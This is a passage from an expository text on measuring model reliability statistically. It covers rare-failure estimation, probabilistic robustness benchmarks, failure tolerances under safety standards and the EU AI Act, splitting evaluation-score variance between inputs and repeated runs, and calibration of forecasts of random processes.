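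3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the 100 survivors.
4. Move each of the 1,000 perturbations by a series of small random steps. A procedure called Metropolis–Hastings accepts or rejects each step so that, in the long run, the perturbations follow the original distribution restricted to scores above the level. It rejects any step that falls below the level.
5. Set the next level from the new scores, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
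6. Multiply the shares that passed each level.

The method is adaptive because the scores determine the levels as the test proceeds. In an idealised case with six levels, each passed with a probability of 0.1 and the last one being failure itself, the estimate is

$$\hat p = 0.1^6 = 0.000001.$$

With 20 steps per move, this takes 1,000 runs of the model for the first level and 20,000 for each of the other five, or about 101,000 in total. If the perturbations at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Simple random sampling would need about 18.5 million draws to match that.

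In practice, the perturbations are not independent, because each copy starts in the same place as a survivor. If the copies move too little, 1,000 perturbations may contain no more information than a few dozen independent ones. The true error is then much larger than the formula gives.

The method can also miss a whole type of failure. Suppose the model overlooks a tumour when the lungs appear very short, and its score rises steadily as they get shorter. Suppose it also overlooks the tumour when a rare stripe from the detector crosses it, but the score stays low unless the stripe is in that position. The early levels select perturbations with short lungs, so the stripes disappear from the sample. If short lungs cause one failure in a million and stripes cause two, the tester will report a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is three in a million.

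Sometimes the levels stop rising before they reach zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method then gives only a statistical estimate that failures are absent or extremely rare. Finding even one failure proves that the model can fail. They report that their method could reproduce formal verification results on benchmark problems and also worked on larger networks.

The tester can check the estimate by repeating the procedure several times from new draws and comparing the results. They can also apply the procedure to a milder failure that occurs about once in a thousand draws and compare the result with that of simple sampling, which is reliable at that rate. Neither check is certain to reveal a type of failure that every run misses. Zhao describes faster variants, including one that uses the model's gradients to guide the moves, but these still need a score that gives some indication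 that failure is near.

### Calculating a bound from the network itself

Sampling is unnecessary if one can prove from the network's structure that failures are rare. Zhao identifies PROVEN, published in 2019, as the first method of this kind. It bounds the network's output with two linear functions and then applies Hoeffding's inequality to them.

Suppose that noise changes each pixel independently, by at most $c$ in either direction and by zero on average. Let $g$ be the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one. If the analysis shows that

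$$g(x+\delta) \ge b + \sum_i a_i\delta_i$$

for all permitted noise, with $b>0$, the model can fail only if the sum falls to $-b$ or lower. The probability of that is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{b^2}{2c^2\sum_i a_i^2}\right).$$

For an image of 10,000 pixels with every $a_i$ equal to 1, $c = 0.01$ and $b = 6$, the bound is $e^{-18}$, or about 15 in a billion, and computing it requires no random draws. Ruling out failure altogether would require $b$ to exceed 100, since the noise could lower every pixel at once. A guarantee against nearly all random noise can therefore be much easier to obtain than a guarantee against every perturbation.

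However, the linear functions usually fit less tightly as a network gets deeper. Once $b$ is negative, the calculation gives no useful bound, even if the model almost never fails. The method also requires access to the network's weights, and this version assumes independent noise. When a patient lies further to the left, thousands of pixels change together, which violates that assumption. For rotations and shifts, the studies in Zhao's overview use simple random sampling and calculate confidence limits from the results.

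### Failure rates of 229 image classifiers

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers built with ten network architectures and 13 training methods, on seven datasets. It measured average probabilistic robustness and the share of images whose failure probability is at most $\rho$. It also tested each model against deliberate attacks. The table shows results for one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel by at most the stated amount, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

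| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Average robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Average robustness, noise up to 0.12 | Images with at most 1% failures, noise up to 0.03 | Accuracy under a strong attack (C&W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Images with random uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Conditional value-at-risk of the loss | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
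| Adversarial training (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 49.2% |
| AT-PR, a hybrid method | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 47.4% |

A low average failure rate can hide a small group of images on which a model fails much more often. Under the weaker noise, the standard model fails in only 2.4% of cases, but about 10% of images have a failure probability above 1%. The other 90% can contribute at most 0.9 percentage points to that 2.4%, so the 10% account for at least 60% of all failures.

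Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbations chosen to do the most damage, made models more robust to random noise than training on random noise did. Zhang and colleagues say this gives probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods of training for it.

However, their robustness figures cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. They argue that keeping a wrong answer under noise is not meaningful robustness, and they corrected an earlier evaluation that included such images. This is reasonable for studying stability, but it leaves out errors that matter to a user. Multiplying accuracy by average robustness roughly estimates the share of all images that the model classifies correctly under noise, ignoring the few that noise happens to correct. With noise up to 0.03, this share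 is about 93% for the model trained on random noise and 84% for the adversarially trained one. With noise up to 0.12, the shares are about 66% and 80%. Which model is better therefore depends on how much noise a real camera produces.

Robustness also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. At the 0.12 setting, the standard model's robustness was 47.1% under uniform noise but only 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.8% under Laplace noise. A tester who knows only the approximate size of the noise cannot tell which figure applies.

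### When the perturbation distribution is unknown

A cautious response to this problem is to consider a set of plausible distributions and report the worst result. The range of failure rates for repeat errors of 1.7 to 2.5 mm was a simple case, with one uncertain number. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* generalises this by defining robustness as

$$R_{\min}(x,y) = \inf_{\omega\in\mathcal P} P_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot|x)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

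where $\mathcal P$ is the set of permitted distributions. The result can't be higher than the robustness under any single distribution in the set, and it can't be lower than worst-case robustness. If $\mathcal P$ includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the two extremes meet: the tester can choose a distribution that always produces a failure whenever one exists. The measure thus moves the difficult decision from choosing one distribution to choosing a set.

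To estimate the minimum robustness, the paper uses a mixture of normal distributions. A small neural network sets the mixture's weights, centres and spreads, and training adjusts them so that the classifier fails more often. The tester then draws perturbations from the trained mixture and counts failures on new images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, robustness was 97.2% under uniform noise and 76.3% under the learned distribution. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more categories, the figures were 95.2% and 53.2%. A strong attack reduced robustness to zero on both datasets.

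The estimate is lower than those for common noise distributions, but it is not a guaranteed minimum because the search may miss a worse distribution. The paper's results indicate that it does. A distribution that can vary with the image should be at least as damaging as one that is the same for all images, because the options include using the same distribution for every image. Yet in a comparison on CIFAR-10, robustness was 84.2% when the distribution could depend on the image and 73.3% when it could not. The result also depends on which network supplies the image features for the search, and replacing one network with another raised an estimate from 76.3% to 86.4%.

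The learned noise may also be unrealistic. The noise distribution behind the 76.3% figure depends on the correct label. A detector's noise does not depend on whether a patient has a tumour, although breathing might if the illness makes it harder to lie still. To get a relevant answer, the tester needs to exclude distributions that the scanner and patients could not produce, which again requires measurement.

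Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, use a bound that needs less information than a full distribution. Let $B$ be a box of volume $V$ that contains nearly all perturbations. Assume that the true probability density inside the box never exceeds $C$, and that the probability of a perturbation outside it is at most $\varepsilon_B$. A uniform distribution on the box has density $1/V$, so the true density is at most $CV$ times the uniform one. For any set $A$ of perturbations that cause failure, it follows that

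$$P_{\text{true}}(A) \le CV\,P_{\text{uniform}}(A) + \varepsilon_B.$$

The tester can therefore sample from the uniform distribution and use the failure rate to bound the true failure probability. Suppose the difference in lung height between two scans lies between −10 and 10 mm in all but 0.05% of cases, and its density is never more than three times the uniform density. Many distributions meet both conditions, including a normal distribution with the earlier standard deviation of 2.8 mm. If the model fails on 0.2% of uniform draws, its true failure probability is at most 3 × 0.2% + 0.05% = 0.65%.

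This works well for one source of variation but quickly becomes useless as sources are added. With ten independent sources, each with a ratio of three, the overall ratio is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so even a uniform failure rate of one in a million gives a bound of about 6%. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by working with the last, linear step of a classifier. There, each wrong answer can overtake the correct one only through movement in one direction, so the box shrinks to an interval.

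They applied the idea to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, changing the layout of prompts or adding typing errors and invisible characters. They certified a prompt if the calculation guaranteed a correct answer for at least 90% of its variants. Under layout changes, their less strict method could certify only 8 to 9% of prompts before they modified the models. The models answered certified prompts correctly almost every time, so the guarantees are very conservative. They estimated the ends of each interval from a sample of variants, so the certificates depend on that sample being representative.

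Extending a certificate to new prompts costs still more. If $s$ of $m$ randomly chosen prompts have certificates, each allowing a failure probability of $\phi$, the guaranteed accuracy on new prompts with random changes is at least

$$(1-\phi)\max\left\{0,\; \frac{s}{m}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2m}}\right\}$$

with confidence $1-\psi$. Zhou and colleagues set aside 30 examples per task for this calculation. At 95% confidence and $\phi = 0.1$, the guarantee could not exceed 68% even if all 30 had certificates. The limit comes from the number of prompts, and trying more variants of each would not raise it.

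### Setting a tolerance

Judging a model by its failure rate requires deciding how much failure is acceptable. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that this tolerance is an extra parameter that needs justification. A finite sample cannot show exactly whether a model meets the tolerance, so the tester must also choose a confidence level, which they think makes the evaluation even more confusing. They instead use hypothesis testing to estimate a single overall quantity. Their objection is fair when researchers choose a tolerance for convenience. But a hospital deciding whether to use a model must accept some rate of failure, whether or not it states one, and how much failure it can accept is a separate question from how certain it wants to be that the model stays within that limit.

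To choose the rate, the hospital can start from the model's operational profile, an engineering term for a description of how often each kind of use occurs. Suppose the model fails on 0.1% of routine scans, 1% of emergency scans and 10% of scans made at the bedside with a portable machine. In a hospital where these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of scans, the overall failure rate is 0.28%. In one where they make up 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 1.18%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the model would pass only in the first hospital.

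The tolerance also needs a unit. According to Zhao, engineers count failures per hour for systems that run continuously, and use the probability of failure per demand for systems that respond to separate requests. For the scan-reading model, each scan is a demand. Suppose a hospital makes 70,000 scans a year, of which 2% show a tumour, and accepts that the model may miss at most one tumour a year because of repeat variation. That is one miss in 1,400 tumours, or about 0.07%.

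To demonstrate such a rate, the model would have to be tested on about 4,200 patients with tumours without a failure. The company's 50,000 scans contain only about 1,000 tumours, and the company has already used those scans for training. Even 1,000 new tumour patients without a failure would not rule out about four misses a year. The hospital would have to accept more misses, find more patients or keep a safeguard that catches the model's errors.

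A safeguard changes the calculation because patients are harmed when the whole system fails. Suppose the model misses 2% of tumours and a radiologist who reads the same scans misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.1%. But faint tumours are hard for both to detect, so their errors are not independent. If the radiologist misses 40% of the tumours that the model misses, the joint rate is 0.8%. Zhao therefore warns against judging safety from the model alone, and considers carrying estimates and their uncertainty through to the whole system an open problem.

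Safety standards base the accepted failure rate on the consequences of failure. IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For protective functions that operate at most about once a year, the upper limits run from one failure in ten demands to one in 10,000. By the rule for tests without failures, demonstrating the strictest limit takes about 30,000 independent demands. The company could not apply these limits directly, because its model responds to thousands of demands a year, and the standard sets limits per hour for frequent demands. DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, also sets stricter requirements when the consequences of failure are worse.

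Zhao also mentions two broader principles. The first requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a maker who could cheaply halve the failure rate should do so even if the model already meets a limit. The second requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Under the second, the hospital would measure how often its radiologists miss a tumour on one of two repeated scans and use that rate as the model's limit.

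### Robustness requirements in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, including many used in healthcare, to be robust. Article 15, which Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) examine in *Lost in Vagueness*, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults, but gives no measure, test or acceptable failure rate. The law leaves these details to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

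Tamponi and colleagues found that the standards were also too general. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted gave an overview of methods for neural networks. Other standards were in preparation, but they had missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 and were expected to be finished in early 2026.

A single failure rate for all high-risk systems would not solve the problem, as one comparison shows. Two studies measured how much a standard accuracy score changed for neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer model against deliberate attacks. The other tested a tuberculosis model, trained on patients in China, on patients in the United States. A good score in either test would reveal little about the risk examined in the other.

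Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards that set out shared terms and principles, and more specific standards that list the relevant perturbations, tests and thresholds for each field. They also want the European standardisation organisations to maintain a collection of recommended methods. Companies could contribute to it by sharing their experience and proposing new methods. This would give providers better guidance, but somebody would still have to justify each threshold with evidence about how the model is used and what harm it could cause.

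*The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law gives companies more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

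## Separating differences between inputs from randomness in repeated runs

A single test score mixes two kinds of chance. Suppose the scan-reading model finds the tumour in 280 of 400 patients who have one, a score of 70%. The score would have been different with 400 other patients, because some tumours are fainter than others. It would also have been different if the technicians had scanned the same 400 patients again.

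A run is one scan of a patient together with the model's answer or, for a language model, one answer to a question. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Randomness between repeated runs can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of software agents (language models that use tools) ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, while developers often announce improvements of only two or three points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most probable word, because parallel hardware does not round numbers identically on every run.

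### Splitting the variance of a score

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model succeeds on input $i$, and let $Y$ be the result of one run on a randomly drawn input, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

$$Var(Y) = \underbrace{Var(p_i)}_{\sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\sigma_w^2}.$$

The between-input variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the success probability differs from one input to the next. The within-input variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of repeated runs on the same input.

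Averaging $K$ runs on each input divides only the within-input variance by $K$, because the runs share the same $p_i$. Averaging over $N$ independently drawn inputs then divides both parts by $N$, which gives the earlier formula for patients and perturbations:

$$Var(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}.$$

The statistical methods are standard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies them to language models by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions.

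Suppose the model finds the tumour with a probability of 0.9 in half of the patients and 0.5 in the other half. The average is 0.7, and every patient lies 0.2 away from it, so the between-input variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The within-input variance is the average of $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.5 \times 0.5$, which is 0.17. With 400 patients, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{400}+\frac{0.17}{400K}},$$

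or 0.023 for one scan per patient and 0.012 for ten. It never falls below 0.010, however many scans the technicians make. All 400 patients come from one hospital, so neither term includes the variation between hospitals.

### When to add inputs and when to add runs

Running as many inputs as possible once each is best only if adding an input takes no more resources than repeating a run on an existing one. Adding an input usually takes more, because someone has to find it and establish the right answer.

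Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best compromise. If a new input costs $c_x$ and a run costs $c_r$, then $N$ inputs with $K$ runs each cost $N(c_x + Kc_r)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest at

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_x}{\sigma_b^2\,c_r}}.$$

Suppose recruiting a patient and confirming her tumour costs as much as ten scans, and the company can pay for the equivalent of 8,000 scans. The formula gives about 6.5 scans per patient.

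| Scans per patient | Patients the budget covers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 727 | 0.0170 |
| 3 | 615 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 500 | 0.0117 |
| 30 | 200 | 0.0151 |

Few patients would agree to six scans, but most of the gain comes from the second and third. If the tester simulates repeat scans by perturbing a recorded one, extra runs take almost no effort, and the number of patients soon becomes the limiting factor.

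The benefit of repeated runs depends on the ratio of the two variances. Compared with a single run per input, unlimited runs divide the variance of the score by $1+\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$. This factor is 5.25 in the invented example, but it can be far lower. Zhou, Wen and colleagues had 16 language models solve 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts, and an automatic judge checked all 15,840 programs. For the 14 models with consistent settings, the median factor was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71. Even unlimited runs would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, the models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, so there was little randomness to average away.

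These figures apply to a temperature of 0.3, below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies of repeated attempts at programming problems. A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would probably raise the factor.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The between-input variance is then 1/12 and the within-input variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is right every time on half of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. The within-input variance falls to zero, but the between-input variance rises to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

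Changing the temperature may also change the score itself. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives the right answer as the score. This removes the variance between runs on the same input without changing the temperature, as averaging an unlimited number of runs would.

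### A fixed set of inputs or a wider population

The variance to use in the error bar depends on what the score is meant to describe. If it describes accuracy only on the inputs in the test, their selection is not a source of error, and the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(NK)$. If the inputs represent a wider population, the term for variance between inputs must be added. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on the test inputs "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider population "generalized accuracy".

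A hospital needs an uncertainty estimate that includes differences between inputs as well as randomness in repeated runs, because the model will read scans of patients who were not in the test. Less often, only the fixed set of test inputs matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance.

Treating all $NK$ results as independent gives an interval that is too wide for the problems tested and too narrow for new problems of the same kind. In the data of Zhou, Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems, and pooling its 495 runs gives a 95% interval 8.6 percentage points wide. For these 99 problems alone, the correct width is 4.1 points. The pooled interval is wider because it includes lasting differences in difficulty as if they were random noise. For new problems, the correct width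 is 18.2 points. Across the 14 models, the pooled interval was typically about twice as wide as it should be for the problems tested and half as wide as it should be for new ones.

For a wider population, the interval is too narrow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(K-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs on the same input. For the 400 patients with ten scans each, $\rho$ is 0.19 and the factor 1.65. The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each input first and to calculate the standard error from the $N$ averages.

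NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, shows that two tasks with the same average score can differ considerably in how much variation comes from the questions and how much from randomness between runs. The tested language models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent across runs than on the logic task, but their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the logic score, and extra questions would reduce it more for the table score. Keller and colleagues estimate the two sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions about the data.

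### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Suppose the company has a new version of its model that finds tumours with a probability of 0.93 in the first half of the patients and 0.53 in the second, which is 3 percentage points higher than the old version's probability for every patient. If the tester ran each version on a separate group of 400 patients, one group might happen to have fainter tumours. In a paired comparison, the tester runs both versions on the same patients. A faint tumour then lowers both results, and much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other.

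If $\omega^2$ is the variance across inputs of the difference between the two success probabilities, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the within-input variances of models A and B, the variance of the difference in scores is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{NK}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is zero, because the improvement is the same for every patient. The standard errors of the difference are then:

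| | 1 scan per patient | 10 scans per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients for each version | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Same patients for both versions | 0.029 | 0.009 |

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. A difference of 0.03 meets this only when pairing and repetition are combined. Pairing removes the differences between patients, but with one scan per patient, most of the noise comes from the scans. Repetition alone reduces the scan noise but leaves the differences between patients.

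The table assumes that the two versions use separate scans. If they use the same scans, part of the scan noise also cancels. But pairing helps less if different patients are difficult for the two versions, because $\omega^2$ is then larger.

Miller turns the formula around to plan a test. The number of inputs needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ with a probability of 80%, at the 5% level, is

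$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

For the two versions and a difference of 0.03, this gives about 2,850 patients with one scan each, or 285 with ten.

### How large the parts are in practice

Wang measured these variances for more than 100,000 pairs of language models, using millions of answers to individual questions. Some tests, such as the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, had about 1,000 answers per model and question, but public leaderboards supplied only one for others, such as the programming tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used.

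Wang distinguishes three kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, data noise comes from the choice of questions, and total noise combines the two. In the notation above, the three correspond to the within-input variance, the between-input variance and their sum.

On most tests, the total noise of a paired comparison, measured as the standard error of the difference between two similarly accurate models, was close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the accuracy of either model and $N$ is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, this is 2.2 points. If each model attempted every task once, a leaderboard reader can therefore doubt any lead below about 4.4 points, which is two standard errors.

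Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives the smallest difference that would be significant for two typical models with an accuracy of about 50%:

| | One answer per question | Averaged answers |
|---|---|---|
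| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

The same happened when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. The difference was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison and 3.5 after averaging the results of five successive saved versions from each run.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that repeated runs gain little, which seems to contradict Wang's result. Most of the disagreement arises because they measured the precision of a single score, whereas Wang measured differences between scores. For GPT-4.1 in their data, the between-input variance was 0.188 and the within-input variance was 0.055, so unlimited runs per input would divide the variance of its score by only 1.3 compared with one run. Suppose a second model has the same variances, and the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. If both models are tested on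 the same inputs, the between-input part of the variance of their difference is $2 \times 0.188 \times 0.1$, or about 0.038, and the within-input part is 0.11. Unlimited runs would then divide the variance of the difference by 3.9.

Temperature accounts for some of the rest. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while total noise was similar at both. Pairing also cannot make up for a very small test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used paired comparisons to rank their models, but with 99 problems they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks.

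Wang advises people who build tests to measure all three kinds of noise once, across many pairs of models, and to publish results for each question. Experimenters can then take the total noise from a chart, or use the rule of thumb, instead of analysing every comparison from scratch. Someone looking for a small effect in a controlled experiment should estimate the parts separately and average over more answers if prediction noise dominates.

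However, averaging is not always appropriate. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. If users take each model's most common answer over many runs, both models will almost always be right, so the difference in average scores does not matter to those users. Wang's data also cover only tests that mark answers as right or wrong.

### Adding the prompt as a source of variation

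Someone who uses a language model also decides how to word the request. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) divided the variance of outputs among the model, the prompt and repeated sampling in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for alternative uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. They measured the number of ideas and their originality, which an automatic system scored from 1 to 5. The last figure in the "interaction" row is 100% minus the other shares.

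| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated answers, same model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Interaction: prompts that suit some models better than others | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Sampling randomness between repeated answers accounts for 10% to 34% of the variance, so judging a prompt by one answer is risky. If a tester gives the same model two of these prompts once each, only the other three sources of variance contribute to the difference between the answers. By these figures, sampling accounts for about 18% of the variance of that difference for originality and 69% for the number of ideas. Averaging 100 answers per prompt would reduce these shares to about 0.2% and 2%.

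Some of the prompts behind the 36% figure asked for more originality, for instance by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, so the figure does not measure sensitivity to irrelevant wording. The four prompts with small changes, such as a paraphrase or spelling errors, scored about the same as the plain request, and the share would have been much smaller with only those five prompts. All such percentages depend on which models and prompts the researchers included. Haase and colleagues also used a single creative task and each provider's default settings, and their figure for repeated answers may include effects of server load or unannounced updates.

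### Ways the calculation goes wrong

The formulas assume that inputs are independent, but test makers often collect them in groups. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a hospital archive may hold five scans of one patient from different years. If the model misreads the passage or the patient's anatomy is unusual, several results go wrong together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The tester adds up the deviations from the mean score within each group, squares each group's total, and sums the squares:

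$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the score on input $i$, $\bar s$ the mean score and $c$ runs over the groups. On DROP, a reading test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions carried only about a ninth of the information that their number suggested. On MGSM, which contains translations of the same mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.9. On a third test, it rose by only 10%. Wang's measurements do not include this correction, so they may understate data noise on tests with grouped questions.

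If the tester runs each input only once, the total variance is still correct for a wider population, but the tester cannot split it into differences between inputs and randomness between runs. A score of 70% gives a total variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ whether the model misses every patient 30% of the time or always misses the same 30% of patients.

Repeating the whole test on the same inputs shows how much the scores vary because of randomness in the runs, but not how much they would vary with different inputs. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten runs. By the formula, the score from a single run has a total standard error of 2.1 points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks, so the choice of tasks contributes about as much variance as the runs do.

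Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per input. The raw estimate of the between-input variance is too high, because chance makes inputs look more different than they are, so the tester needs to subtract the estimated within-input variance divided by $K$, the number of runs per input. With two scans for each of the 400 patients, the variance of the observed success rates would be about $0.04 + 0.17/2 = 0.125$, about three times the true between-input variance. The correction matters most in paired comparisons, where the between-input variance is small. In a check on MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found a relative error of about 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

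No formula can correct for test inputs that were not sampled from a stated population. Zhou, Wen and colleagues took the most recent public problems from one website. They acknowledge that these are a complete collection from one period, not a random draw, and that treating them as a sample is an idealisation, so they also report intervals for the fixed set. A company that tests its model on 400 archived patients has the same problem if the archive kept mainly the clear cases. The standard error of 0.010 then applies to a population of mainly clear cases, which is unlike the patients any hospital treats. Adding another thousand patients from the same archive would make the estimate more precise but no more representative. Before the test, the company should write down which patients the score is to represent, for example all adults referred for a chest scan in one year, and draw the 400 at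 random from that list.

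## Testing models of processes whose outcomes are random

So far, each input has had one right answer. A scan, for example, either shows a tumour or does not. Many models instead forecast processes that are random. If the same forest caught fire twice at the same spot and in the same wind, different trees would burn. Epidemics and share prices also depend partly on chance. A tester who compares a forecast with a single real fire cannot tell directly whether a mismatch comes from a bad model or an unusual fire.

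Researchers study such processes with stochastic simulators, programs whose results can differ between runs with the same settings. Lüthen, Marelli and Sudret (2022), in *A spectral surrogate model for stochastic simulators computed from trajectory samples*, write the result as $M(x,\omega)$, where $x$ stands for the settings and $\omega$ for everything that chance decides. Holding $x$ fixed and varying $\omega$ gives a random variable, such as the area burnt in many simulated fires in the same forest. Holding $\omega$ fixed and varying $x$ gives an ordinary function, which they call a trajectory. A trajectory could show how the burnt area would change with tree density if chance played out the same way, whereas a real fire gives the burnt area for only one $x$ and one $\omega$.

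### One outcome and the probabilities of all outcomes

Suppose a cell on a forest map burns in 30% of runs from the same start. Let $p$ be this probability, let $b$ be 1 if the cell burns and 0 if not, and let $q$ be a model's forecast. The expected squared error is

$$E[(q-b)^2] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

When the true probability is 0.3, forecasting 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.21 and forecasting 0 gives 0.30, so the correct probability scores better. No forecast can average below 0.21, because the fire itself is random.

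Many tests first turn the forecast into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, a forecast of 30% risk and a forecast of no risk both become "no fire", although a fire service would treat them very differently. Recall, the share of burning cells that the model predicted, is then zero for both. Precision, the share of predicted fires that occurred, is undefined because neither forecast predicts any.

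Kumar, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Has the Deep Neural Network Learned the Stochastic Process?*, therefore separate two goals. Fidelity to a realisation is agreement with the outcome that happened. Fidelity to the stochastic process is agreement with the probabilities of all the outcomes that could have happened. To test the second with only observed outcomes, they propose the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the forecasts into $K$ bins and calculates

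$$ECE = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\,\text{frac}(k)-\hat p_k\,\big|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cells in bin $k$, $N$ the total number of cells, $\hat p_k$ the forecast that represents the bin and $\text{frac}(k)$ the share of its cells that burned. If 300 of 1,000 cells burn, the error is 0 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.3 for a forecast of 0.

### The simulated forest fire

Kumar and colleagues simulated fires on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, some with trees and some empty. Burning cells heat their neighbours, and a tree that has absorbed enough heat ignites with a fixed probability. The level of randomness is 100% minus this probability, so at level 20 a sufficiently heated tree ignites with a probability of 80%. At level 0 it always ignites, so the same start always leads to the same fire. The researchers used levels 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The size of the fire varied most at level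 20, and fires tended to die out above that level.

To find the true probabilities, they ran 1,000 simulations with the same trees and ignition points and recorded how often each cell was burning at each step. They ran a separate 1,000 simulations at each level with randomly generated forests and ignition points, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. A neural network took the first 10 steps of a fire as input and forecast each cell's probability of burning for the next 50 steps.

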